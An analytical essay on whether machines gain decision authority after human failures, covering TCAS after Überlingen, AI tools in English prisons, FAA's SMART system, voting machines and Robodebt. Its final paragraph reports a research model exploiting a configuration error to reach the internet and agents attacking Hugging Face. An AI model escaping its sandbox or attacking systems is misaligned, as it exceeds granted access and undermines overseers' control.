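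Seventeen months later, a similar conflict ended in a collision. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were both at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. One Swiss controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and technicians had disabled part of his radar's warning system for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after he began to speak, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev's crew and they followed him. The aircraft hit each other at just under 35,000 feet, and all 71 people on board died, most of them children.

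The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Either set of instructions alone would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level, it would have passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev.

Germany's accident investigators found two immediate causes: the controller had noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew had descended against the TCAS instruction. They also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory international rules. The Tupolev's operating manual gave the controller's instructions priority over TCAS, which it treated as an additional aid. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency, changed its procedures to require pilots to follow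 a TCAS resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. A 2011 regulation made this requirement binding in EU law, except where following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot says the conflict is over.

TCAS's binding advice spans several levels of the authority scale. It remains at level 2 in the sense that TCAS cannot move the controls and a pilot who distrusts it can still do something else. For the controller it is at level 4, because the rules give TCAS's instructions priority over the controller's. For the pilot it is closer to level 3, because the pilot has to carry out the instruction unless there is a safety reason to refuse. TCAS gained this formal authority without gaining any power over the aircraft, so its authority in practice still depends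 on whether pilots comply within a few seconds. Airbus later reduced this dependence with an autopilot mode, first certified on the A380 in 2009, that flies the manoeuvre itself unless the pilot intervenes.

Überlingen also complicates the idea that a human failure moves authority to machines. It could have supported the opposite rule, that pilots should always obey the controller, which would also have resolved the conflict between the controller's instructions and those from TCAS. There was a technical reason to choose TCAS, which updates its information about once a second, while the controller's radar took several seconds. The two TCAS units also coordinate their instructions, which a controller who did not know about the advisories could not do.

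### The delay between decision and use

Quick decisions after accidents did not always put safety systems into use quickly. Congress passed the PTC law within weeks of Chatsworth, but railroads took twelve years to comply. The aviation agency took more than a year to change the rule after Überlingen, but airlines could then apply it almost at once because their aircraft already carried TCAS. The delay after a decision depended mainly on how much equipment was missing and how many organisations had to make theirs work together, and public pressure could do little about either.

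At least 17 people died in the Bronx, Philadelphia, Washington State and South Carolina accidents, after the PTC law had passed but before the system was working on those lines. Dating the transfer of authority to the president's signature in October 2008 would therefore miss the period when the machine had authority on paper but engineers still made every decision.

The table lists the accidents in order. The years to full use run from the decision, not from the accident.

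| Event | Deaths | Earlier proposals | Days to decision | Years to full use | Authority level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikawashima, 1962 | 160 | Cab alarms planned after a 1956 collision | Within months | About 4 | 3 |
| Cerritos, 1986 | 82 | TCAS in development since 1981 | 486 | 6 | 2 |
| Chase, 1987 | 16 | Passenger trains on the line already had automatic control | About 320 | A few, on one corridor | 4 |
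| Silver Spring, 1996 | 11 | Train control on the NTSB's list since 1990 | No machine required | None | No change |
| Überlingen, 2002 | 71 | The 2001 near miss in Japan had exposed the problem | About 510 | Almost none, as TCAS was already on board | 2 by design, 4 over controllers by rule |
| Chatsworth, 2008 | 25 | Recommendations since Darien, and bills passed by both chambers | 34 | 12 | 4 |

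## AI brought in after human errors since 2025: air traffic control and prisons

Since 2025, the British and American governments have bought AI tools soon after widely reported human errors. Britain bought them for prisons in England and Wales after staff freed the wrong people, and the United States bought them for air traffic management after two fatal collisions at or near airports. The railway and cockpit systems of earlier decades gained the authority to stop a train or take priority over a controller. By early December 2026, neither government had announced comparable authority for its new AI tools.

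### Mistaken releases from English prisons

Prisons in England and Wales freed between 31 and 81 people by mistake each year from 2006/07 to 2022/23, according to the House of Commons Library. The total rose to 115 in the year to March 2024 and to 262 in the year to March 2025, roughly one mistake for every 220 correct releases.

Officials offered several explanations. The government had begun releasing some people early because of overcrowding, and staff had trouble working out who was eligible. Charlie Taylor, the chief inspector of prisons, pointed to very inexperienced staff with large caseloads. Lord Timpson, the prisons minister, blamed a lack of investment in digital technology, which left staff working out release dates from "boxes of paperwork".

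The ministry published the record total on 31 July 2025, but ministers announced new release checks only after a notorious case twelve weeks later. A court had sentenced Hadush Kebatu, an asylum seeker, to 12 months for sexual offences against two victims, one a 14-year-old girl. On 24 October a contractor was due to drive him from Chelmsford prison to an immigration removal centre before a flight to Ethiopia. Staff released him instead. According to the *Independent Review into Releases in Error* (Owens, 2026), the prison's reception had its minimum number of officers that day but too few supervisors. One supervising officer was available, but only from 6:30 to 7:45 a.m.

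Wandsworth prison in London then freed Brahim Kaddour-Cherif on 29 October and Billy Smith on 3 November. Police had to search for Kaddour-Cherif, and Smith handed himself in.

The government first responded by giving senior staff more responsibility. David Lammy, the justice secretary, introduced a checklist that governors must complete before any release. He also required a duty governor to be present whenever a prison released a foreign offender early for deportation. Mike Rolfe, who leads a union for prison staff, called the checks "another layer of bureaucracy" and said the government should ask why people no longer wanted to work in prisons.

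A digital team visited Wandsworth in the week after Smith's release. On 10 November, 17 days after Kebatu's release, Timpson told the House of Lords that he had given the team the "green light". Rigley reports in *AI chatbots could be Introduced at HMP Wandsworth after prisoner release blunders* that the team had suggested a chatbot and a program to cross-reference aliases, since some offenders have more than twenty. The government announced a five-point plan on 11 November, and Lammy committed up to £10 million to AI tools.

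This is about as fast as a government can plausibly move, but Timpson had approved only the development of some tools, which is a much smaller step than letting them make decisions. The team was also looking for "quick fixes" at Wandsworth, and these did not necessarily address the error that had started the scandal. A program that matched aliases would probably not have prevented Kebatu's release, because Chelmsford prison knew who he was and its governor had approved his deportation a month earlier.

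### The Owens review and the money that followed

Lammy asked Lynne Owens, a former deputy commissioner of London's Metropolitan Police, to investigate Kebatu's release. After the Wandsworth errors, he expanded the investigation to include other cases. She delivered her review on 27 February 2026, with 33 recommendations.

Owens called mistaken releases "one symptom of a broken system". She blamed a lack of strategic vision, coherent policy and funding, not the people who run prisons day to day. The errors she examined included miscalculated sentences, missed information, wrongly recorded court outcomes and mistaken identity. The prison service had conducted its own investigation at Chelmsford, which produced one report on systemic problems and two for disciplinary purposes. So what Reason calls the person approach and the system approach were both used.

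The government accepted the explanation that the system was at fault and used it to justify technology. Paper records were part of the broken system, so digitising them counted as a repair. The explanation also suited Lammy because he could blame earlier governments for the underinvestment. Human error can therefore lead officials to bring in a machine even when they don't blame an individual clerk. A minister who blames the system has to do more than dismiss somebody, and software is one of the few systemic remedies he can announce quickly.

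On 15 April 2026 he announced a package of up to £82 million. The UK government's *Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors* lists four parts:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Better data, and a single digital identity ("Justice ID") for each person from arrest to release | Up to £50 million |
| Digitising the paperwork behind sentence calculations, and other digital and AI tools, in 2026–27 | Up to £20 million |
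| More manual checks in the courts | £8 million |
| Expanding an existing service that calculates release dates | Up to £4 million |

These parts add up to £82 million, so the £10 million for AI from November 2025 appears to be separate. The £8 million for manual checks, nearly as much as the government first promised for AI, pays for 90 more Crown Court clerks and 75 administrative staff in magistrates' courts.

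### What the prison tools do

The Ministry of Justice's *Releases in error* (2026), the official response to Owens, describes several tools. One extracts key information from documents so that it reaches the right prison in time. Another links a person's records held under different names. By May it had found 1,800 aliases, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Dr Jo Farrar CB OBE, Ministry of Justice Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of a letter to Parliament. A "smart inbox" sorts misdirected emails about offenders.

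These tools mostly inform staff, which puts them at level 1 of the authority scale. The smart inbox sorts emails on its own, but it has no authority over releases. Governors remain accountable for those, and the ministry's response describes no tool that can block one.

The service that calculates release dates has more influence. It applies the sentencing rules, and by April 2026 it covered 98.5% of sentence types. It is formally at level 2 because it proposes a date that staff use. But a clerk who has learned to trust the service may copy the date without recalculating it, and then the software has in effect set the release date. The service existed before the April announcement, so the scandal may have sped up its expansion but did not create it.

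The best evidence of prevented errors is for human checks. In March 2026 the ministry introduced hourly checks in the Crown Court to flag every case in which a defendant's custodial status had changed. It credited them with preventing ten mistaken releases by 13 April and 23 by 20 May. At that rate they would prevent about 120 a year, although other checks might have caught some of these errors later. The ministry lists the hourly checks under "human processes and checks", although Beyond the Vote credits the new AI unit with preventing the 23 releases.

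Recorded mistaken releases from prison fell to 179 in the year to March 2026, 32% fewer than the year before. In *Government Response to Independent Review into Releases in Error*, Lammy (2026) told a House of Lords committee that the figures showed his actions were having an effect. His ministry warned that the new figure was not fully comparable with the official statistics, because there had been less time to discover errors. Some are discovered only when the prisoner returns to custody.

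At least part of the fall is probably real, because late discoveries would have to add 83 cases, or 46%, to cancel it. The AI tools are unlikely to explain much of it. Timpson approved them more than halfway through the year, and in April 2026 the ministry said only that it had "begun deploying" them beyond the selected prisons that had tested them. The previous year's total also included errors from the early confusion over who was eligible for early release, and that confusion could have faded without new software. Even after the fall, the total was more than twice the 81 of 2022/23.

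Giving a program the power to block releases would be a much bigger step. Prisons correctly released about 57,000 people in the year to March 2025. If such a program had wrongly blocked 2% of those releases, it would have kept about 1,140 people in prison who should have been free, while preventing at most 262 mistaken releases. A more accurate program would wrongly hold fewer people, but these figures give the ministry a good reason to use software to flag doubtful releases and leave the decision to staff.

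Biometric checks may change this. The government plans to use fingerprints and facial scans to verify prisoners' identities at key points, including release. In April 2026 it promised trials within six months and a full rollout within 18. If a failed match only triggers a warning to the officer, the machine's authority stays at level 1, but if the prison cannot complete the release until the scan matches, it rises to level 4. Such a rule suits identity checks better than sentence calculations because a second scan can resolve many false alarms within minutes.

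### Two collisions in the United States

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB blamed the FAA, as well as individuals, for failures that led to the crash.

The FAA began by restricting what people could do. According to the FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*, it limited helicopter traffic around the airport within days. By March it had permanently closed part of a helicopter route and stopped letting helicopters and airliners near the airport rely on sight to stay apart. It revised its agreements with the military so that military aircraft would broadcast their positions. It also hired more controllers. Some of the new equipment it installed across the country helped controllers see where aircraft and vehicles were on the ground, which is again level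 1.

The controller's error was more obvious in the second collision. At 11:37 p.m. on 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck while landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both pilots died and 39 people went to hospital, according to the NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026). The controller had let the truck cross the runway minutes after clearing the plane to land on it, Cooper reported for CNN.

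Several defences had failed together. One controller was handling two radio frequencies because of another emergency. The airport's warning system raised no alarm because the truck had no transponder to report its position, according to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*. The controller told the truck to stop, but a firefighter on board did not at first realise who the call was for. Red lights at the runway entrance stayed on until about three seconds before the collision, according to PBS News' *NTSB says firefighter heard stop stop before LaGuardia collision*. The truck's crew seems to have had a controller's permission and a red light at the same time, a conflict similar to the one over Überlingen.

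### An AI tool for congestion

Sean Duffy, the US transport secretary, was already overhauling air traffic control when the LaGuardia collision happened. Congress had provided $12.5 billion for new equipment but had not yet funded the AI software he wanted, which might cost another $6–10 billion. In April 2026 he linked this request to human error, saying that "as human beings, we can make mistakes" and that he wanted to give controllers additional tools (CBS News, *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*).

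The software addresses a different problem. On 22 June the FAA announced a contract with the company Air Space Intelligence for two connected systems. The first, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), estimates how much traffic the airspace can handle and how much is coming. The second, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), looks for conflicts between planned flights and suggests changes before the flights depart. Duffy gave the example of a program that predicts congestion 45 days ahead and proposes moving some flights by five or ten minutes.

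FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract, gave the goals as fewer delays, better traffic flow and more capacity, and called the existing airspace "very safe". SMART could help controllers indirectly by reducing their workload, but moving a departure by seven minutes would not stop a fire truck from crossing a runway. A transponder on the truck would have been a much more direct remedy. Officials here and at Wandsworth acted like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, using a human error to support a technology that would probably not have prevented it.

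The product was at least ready, since major airlines already used the company's technology. The head of their trade association said people had talked about such a program for decades. The FAA began limited use at Washington's two main airports and Baltimore's on 21 September, three months after announcing the contract, and the government plans to extend the system nationwide by 2028. *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports* (Kavi and Demirjian, 2026) puts the cost at $875 million, far below the sum mentioned in April, so the contract may cover only part of what Duffy had in mind.

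SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART does not control aircraft and that FAA staff must review its recommendations. This places SMART at level 2. It is used to plan traffic hours or days ahead, and the controllers who talk to pilots keep the same authority as before.

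A required review doesn't guarantee human control, because managers could approve nearly everything SMART suggests. Judging how much SMART decides in practice would require knowing how often managers reject its suggestions, how long they spend on each one and whether they could still plan the day's traffic without it. Human control is easier here than with TCAS, because a manager has several hours to examine a change, while a pilot has seconds to obey an instruction.

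The public was uneasy about the tool. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia who had been sceptical, said after the launch that talking with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries. Officials repeatedly stressed that SMART would not replace people. They had good reason to, because the experiments on trust found that people were less resistant to machines that only advise.

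### Duffy's promise and the lower staffing target

Duffy answered "hell no" when asked whether AI would replace controllers and manage the airspace. A month later, the FAA cut its target for fully certified controllers by 14%, from 14,633 to 12,563. It said it could manage with fewer people through technology and better scheduling, according to The Star's *FAA cuts air traffic controller staffing target* (2026).

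The cut of 2,070 lowered the staffing target, not the number of working controllers, and its immediate effect was to reduce the shortage on paper from about 3,600 to 1,600. The FAA had about 11,000 certified controllers in April 2026, well below either target. In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the agency planned to hire 2,200 trainees that year, 2,300 the next and 2,400 the year after, and expected to have 11,312 certified controllers by the end of the 2028 fiscal year.

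Most of the reduction seems to come from one number in the staffing formula. The "availability factor" allows for leave, training and other time when controllers cannot direct traffic. The FAA lowered it from 2.14 to 1.87. If the target rises and falls in proportion to this factor, the change alone would cut it to

14,633 × 1.87 ÷ 2.14 ≈ 12,787,

which accounts for almost nine-tenths of the reduction. The FAA said the new factor was more accurate and followed the advice of the Transportation Research Board, part of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The controllers' union had no part in the plan and disputed the research behind it, Flying reported.

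The automation in this argument is mainly for scheduling. Local managers schedule controllers and record their hours by hand. The average controller spends about four hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic, and the FAA thinks modern scheduling tools could raise this to more than five. AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target* also lists simulator training and AI among sources of greater efficiency. Duffy's promise is compatible with the lower target because an agency can keep a person in charge of every aircraft while planning to employ fewer people than it once thought necessary.

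Staffing can still affect working authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, busy people accept more of what others propose, and controllers who spend an extra hour a shift on traffic may have less time to question a recommendation. The opposite could happen if the new schedules reduce overtime and leave controllers less tired. The actual number of certified controllers and their overtime hours will be better evidence than the target or the promise.

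### The ROTOR and ALERT bills

Congress responded to the Washington collision with two bills. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025, and the House of Representatives passed the ALERT Act in April 2026. The chambers then spent months negotiating, especially over how far to restrict military flights that do not broadcast their positions. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that by 18 November they had agreed on cockpit equipment but not on the military rules.

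They announced a complete deal on 7 December, 677 days after the collision. The law after Chatsworth took 34 days, but Congress had done most of the work on it before the crash. Both chambers still have to pass the new agreement, probably in a larger year-end package, and President Trump has to sign it.

Many aircraft already have to carry "ADS-B Out", which broadcasts their position. The deal's main provision would require them to carry and use "ADS-B In" as well by the end of 2031, according to *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026). ADS-B In receives other aircraft's broadcasts and shows them to the pilot. The NTSB had repeatedly recommended this requirement, and concluded that ADS-B In could have made the crews near Washington more aware of each other.

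ADS-B In is at level 1. Maria Cantwell, a lead sponsor of the ROTOR Act, describes it as technology that "shows pilots nearby airplanes" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The pilot still decides whether to climb, turn or continue, and controllers don't have to defer to it. The bill therefore gives machines less authority than the TCAS rules do.

The bill would require the FAA only to plan for ACAS X, a newer collision avoidance system that should provide more protection close to the ground, where TCAS gives no instructions. If regulators eventually require ACAS X and tell pilots to follow it, a machine will direct pilots in airspace where people now decide alone.

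The bill also limits human discretion without involving a machine. The military could no longer use its exemption for "sensitive government missions" to hide the positions of routine flights, practice flights or flights carrying other federal officials. The FAA would have to review helicopter routes across the country. Controllers would have had an easier job with their existing equipment if the military had broadcast its positions and the routes had been farther apart.

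### The grounding of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures nationwide for about five hours. An update to the network that connects air traffic control centres had caused a reboot and a crash, according to sources quoted in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). Airlines cancelled more than 2,000 flights the next day (Associated Press, *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out*, 2026). It was the first nationwide stop since January 2023, when another FAA computer system malfunctioned.

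The administration publicly blamed the failure on old, overloaded technology, according to ABC News' *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours* (2026), though a person may have made or approved the update. Duffy asked Congress for more money to upgrade the system, as he had after controllers' mistakes, rather than proposing to return authority to people. By early December the administration had not announced any delay to SMART, and the deal in Congress went ahead.

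The administration blamed "old" equipment, which probably mattered because it separated the network that crashed from the software the administration was buying, much as Longoni and colleagues did when they told participants that the algorithms had little in common. The failure then became an argument for buying more. The grounding could still slow the program if Congress concludes that reliable networks should come before AI, but there was no sign of this in the first weeks.

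### How much authority has moved

Both governments committed money quickly. The changes in authority are much smaller, and some of the most powerful possibilities are still only plans:

| Tool | Status in early December 2026 | Who makes the final decision | Authority level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias matching in prisons | In use | Prison staff | 1 |
| Release-date calculator | In use before the scandal and expanding | Prison staff, who may simply accept the date | 2 |
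| Biometric checks at release | Planned across all prisons by about October 2027 | Not yet clear | 1 if a mismatch only warns staff, 4 if it blocks release |
| SMART | In limited use around Washington | FAA traffic managers | 2 |
| ADS-B In for all aircraft that must broadcast | Agreed by negotiators but not yet law | Pilots | 1 |

In the prisons, the first three premises of the claim hold reasonably well. The October releases drew attention, officials and the press blamed both individuals and the system, and a minister received a proposal within weeks. The fourth is weak. Staff have better information and may rely more on software, but the clearest formal change gave governors more responsibility, and the ministry's best count of prevented errors comes from court checks that it classes as human.

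American air traffic control offers stronger evidence of a transfer of authority, because the FAA now uses an AI system that recommends changes to flights. But this system manages congestion, and officials justify it mainly by the delays it should prevent. Agencies also adopt similar software without a disaster to prompt them. No machine has gained authority over a controller or a pilot because of the two collisions, and the equipment that Congress may require would not change that.

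## Whether the transfer lasts: backlash, withdrawal and return

The AI tools in English prisons and American air traffic control are too new to show whether a machine keeps the authority it gains after a human failure. Older cases show that organisations take authority away from machines that fail badly, often years late, but rarely return to their earlier arrangements. More often they keep the machine and add human review, or later bring in a different machine with less authority.

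Most of the machines in these cases were introduced to save money or speed up work rather than in response to a scandal, so the cases test only the fifth premise of the claim, that the transfer lasts. The list also includes only cases in which something went wrong, so it exaggerates how often reversals happen. Japan's train stops and TCAS, for example, have kept their authority for decades.

### Backlash against officials and against machines

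Zürn and Alter (2020), in *Theorizing Backlash Politics*, describe backlash as a distinct kind of political conflict with three necessary elements: its supporters want to return to an earlier social condition, their goals or tactics are extraordinary, and their cause has entered mainstream public debate. Nostalgia, emotional appeals and taboo-breaking often accompany backlash, but the definition does not require them.

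A prison officers' union that asks ministers to scrap a release program wants to restore an earlier arrangement, but it is using ordinary tactics. If officers disabled the program in every prison and the dispute led the news for weeks, that would be backlash. The political scientist Johanna Speyer objects that the definition barely distinguishes backlash from ordinary disputes over norms. Her objection has some force here, because people are quicker to call a tactic extraordinary when they dislike it.

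Backlash against failing officials can shift authority to machines. Voters who think lenient clerks have abandoned a stricter prison system may demand a program that enforces every sentence to the day, as a new way to restore the old system. Backlash against machines, by contrast, aims to return authority to the clerks.

American elections are an example of the second kind. After the 2020 election, supporters of Donald Trump spread false claims that voting machines had switched votes, and some campaigned for hand counts. In January 2023 the supervisors of Shasta County, California, voted to end the county's contract with the voting machine manufacturer Dominion, and they later planned to count ballots by hand. The state banned hand counts in most elections that October, and the county went on using machines from another company.

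### What remains after a crisis

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew like a ratchet through wars and depressions. It takes on new powers in a crisis and gives up some of them afterwards, but keeps more than it would have had without the crisis. Officials and businesses that benefit from the powers defend them, and the public gets used to them.

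Federal spending around the First World War fits this pattern. It rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, and had fallen to $2.9 billion by 1927. The share of the increase that remained was

(2.9 − 0.7) ÷ (18.5 − 0.7) ≈ 12%.

Some of that was inflation, and a growing country might have spent more anyway. Nobody can observe what spending would have been without the war, which makes Higgs's claim hard to test. In 1961, the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had described a similar pattern in British spending, and later statistical tests of their idea gave mixed results.

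Higgs cared more about powers than budgets, and the railways show how the two can differ. The US government took over the railroads in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920. The law that returned them also gave federal regulators the power they used in 1922 to order automatic train control. They relaxed that order in 1930. The regulators' new power outlasted the war, but the machines' authority over train crews lasted only a few years on many lines. Some crisis powers disappear completely. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, a central law of the New Deal, less than two years after Congress passed it.

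Governments sometimes do too much in a crisis, which is another reason to expect reversals. In *Policy Overreaction*, Moshe Maor (2012) uses the term for policies that impose social costs, real or perceived, without matching benefits. The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is a common example. After an outbreak at an army base, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the campaign in December after some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysing illness.

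Maor's concept is hard to apply without hindsight, since the same campaign would have looked wise if the flu had spread. Overreactions can also last. The regulator estimated that positive train control (PTC) costs far more than it saves in accidents, yet it now operates on every mile of track where it is required. Once the railroads had paid for the equipment, removing it would have recovered little of the money, and people would have blamed any later crash on whoever removed it.

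### American voting machines after 2000

The 2000 presidential election depended on Florida, where George W. Bush led by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Many counties used punch cards, and canvassing boards held them up to the light to decide whether a dented or hanging scrap of card counted as a vote. On 12 December the Supreme Court stopped the recount, objecting that the standards varied from place to place. The public blamed officials, voters, a confusing ballot in Palm Beach County and the punch-card equipment, so the failure was only partly human.

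Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act, which President Bush signed on 29 October 2002, 721 days after the election. It authorised about $3.9 billion, part of it to replace punch-card and lever machines. It also required every polling place to have a machine that disabled voters could use privately, and named electronic machines as one way to comply. Many states bought touchscreens that stored votes only in computer memory. The act required a paper record, but officials accepted a printout that was made after the polls closed and that no voter had checked.

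This was a larger change on the authority scale than it looked. Machines had counted punch cards too, but people could examine the cards and overrule the count. A recount on a paperless machine mostly produced the same totals. The machine was effectively at level 5, because nobody had an independent record to correct its count.

About 12% of registered voters lived in places that used electronic voting machines in 2000, according to Election Data Services, a consultancy that tracked voting equipment. The share rose to about 29% in 2004 and peaked at about 38% in 2006, though by then some of the machines had printers that showed voters a paper record.

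In 2004, voting machines in Carteret County, North Carolina, ran out of memory and lost more than 4,400 votes. In 2006, about 18,000 ballots cast in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no choice in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. Congress's audit office later found no evidence that the machines had malfunctioned, and a badly laid out screen may have led voters to miss the race. But without paper ballots, officials could not look for the missing votes.

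North Carolina required paper records in 2005. Florida passed a law in 2007 that returned most of its voters to paper ballots for the 2008 election. Maryland also voted in 2007 to switch to paper but did not do so until 2016, partly because it was still paying for its touchscreens and had no money for replacements. Virginia withdrew its remaining paperless machines in September 2017, two months before an election for governor, after hackers at a conference broke into several models. About a fifth of American votes still had no paper record in 2016. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, estimates that about 2% had none in 2024.

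Paperless voting machines spread for about four years after the act, then almost disappeared over the next eighteen. Their share ended up lower than in 2000, so this part of the transfer was reversed. But hand-counting did not return. Optical scanners now count most paper ballots, and their totals stand unless an audit or recount corrects them, which puts them at about level 3. The computerised statewide voter lists that the act required have also survived.

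The campaign for paper had a backward-looking goal. But computer scientists and state officials pursued it mainly through lawsuits, technical reviews and new laws, so most of it was ordinary politics under Zürn and Alter's definition.

Maor's concept applies to only part of the act. In 2001, researchers at Caltech and MIT found that machines recorded no valid vote for president on 2.5% of punch-card ballots, 2.3% of ballots cast on electronic machines and 1.5% of optically scanned ballots. Legislators therefore had evidence that the electronic machines of the time were barely better than the punch cards they would replace. But the political scientist Charles Stewart estimated that better equipment and procedures saved about a million votes in 2004. Replacing punch cards was worthwhile, but it was a serious mistake to replace so many of them with machines that left nothing to recount.

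### Robodebt and the cancelled payments

Australia's Robodebt system ran from 2016 to 2020 and demanded money from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The government hoped to save A$4.77 billion, according to Moynihan's *Robodebt*. Automation let the government pursue many more people than civil servants could have investigated individually.

The system treated people's income as steady. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The annual total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the claimant seems to have had undeclared earnings in every fortnight on benefits. Claimants then received a request for proof to the contrary. If they left several notices unanswered, the system registered the debt, and the government could take their tax refunds or send debt collectors.

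This resembles level 3, because the machine acted unless somebody stopped it. But stopping it was up to the claimant, who might have moved house or have no internet access. On the website, people who clicked "Next" without reading to the bottom of the page admitted the debt and could no longer contest it.

Compliance officers reported the errors in early 2016, and a national welfare charity asked the government to suspend the program that December. The program survived an ombudsman's investigation, two Senate inquiries and a series of tribunal cases. Moynihan attributes its survival partly to managers measuring success by gross savings rather than accuracy, and partly to policymakers' reluctance to admit a flaw they were responsible for. The government ended the program only after a federal court ruled it unlawful. The government agreed to a A$1.8 billion settlement, and almost 381,000 people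 received compensation or had their debts reduced to zero.

Robodebt's failure did not stop the Australian government from using another automated system for welfare decisions, although Longoni and colleagues found that people generalise readily from one algorithm's failure to others. This second system enforced the activities that jobseekers must complete to keep their payments, and it was making unlawful decisions even while a royal commission investigated Robodebt. In April 2022 Parliament gave staff discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but nobody added this step to the software. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 9,642 people by July 2024.

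The error went unnoticed until September 2023, when outside lawyers advising on another matter pointed it out. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, the department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. If the cancellations came at a steady rate, about 3,500 of the 9,642 people lost their payments after the warning.

Here Parliament had reduced the machine's formal authority, but its authority in practice stayed the same. The ombudsman found that the system had constrained staff's use of their discretion, and that staff had not considered using it. A count of reversals based on statutes would have included one in 2022, more than two years before jobseekers noticed any difference. The department has since paid compensation and promised not to restart automatic cancellations until its systems comply with the law, so they could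 return.

### Michigan's two systems

Michigan introduced an automated system called MiDAS in 2013 to find fraud in unemployment claims. In the system's first two years, the state used it to accuse more than 40,000 people and demanded about five times what they had received in benefits. The state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 cases marked as fraud and found no fraud in 93% of them, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Like Robodebt, MiDAS averaged people's income. It also treated any discrepancy in the data as fraud.

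Because fraud is rare, a program can have such a high error rate among the claims it flags and still classify most claims correctly. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that a program catches 90% of those but also flags 12% of the honest ones. It flags 900 fraudulent claims and 11,880 honest ones, so 93% of the flagged claims are honest, although the program classifies 88% of all claims correctly.

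Michigan paid settlements to many of the people it had wrongly accused. In March 2026 a different state department told legislators that it was using AI to review food-aid cases. The tool reads each case before the state pays and flags discrepancies for staff, who remain responsible for every decision. That puts the tool at level 1 or 2. The earlier system made findings, and people could get a human to examine them only by appealing to a judge.

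A federal law prompted the change by requiring states to pay part of the cost of food aid according to their payment error rate. Michigan's staff could check only a small share of cases by hand. The lesson of MiDAS seems to have affected how the state designed the new system more than whether it adopted one. Staff may still come to follow the flags without checking them, and the federal formula gives the department little reason to prevent this, because wrongly rejecting an applicant does not count as an error.

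### Military errors without a withdrawal

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, revealed that the report was false and quoted a source who said it had "almost started a war". Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Before the operation began, somebody discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

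Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, notes that a person wrote the analysis but relied on the model's false claims. The incident can therefore count against the analyst as easily as against the chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, made this point to Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*: "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where its data came from.

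Within two weeks of CNN's report, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for drones and AI, part of a drive to adopt AI that had begun in January. The Pentagon did not announce any withdrawal of AI from intelligence work. An American strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed more than 150 people, mostly children, on the first day of the war, did not lead to a withdrawal either. Keating reports that outdated data in the military's Maven targeting system was the likely cause, and that Palantir, which developed Maven, upgraded it to recheck its intelligence before recommending a target.

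Several things protected these systems. The ship incident stayed secret for months and harmed nobody, so it lacked the sudden publicity of a focusing event. The victims at Minab were foreign civilians, who cannot vote in the United States. Officials also fear that even a temporary withdrawal would put the country behind China.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company resumed on 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This was its second halt in three months, after one that followed a July cyberattack by its agents on the AI startup Hugging Face.

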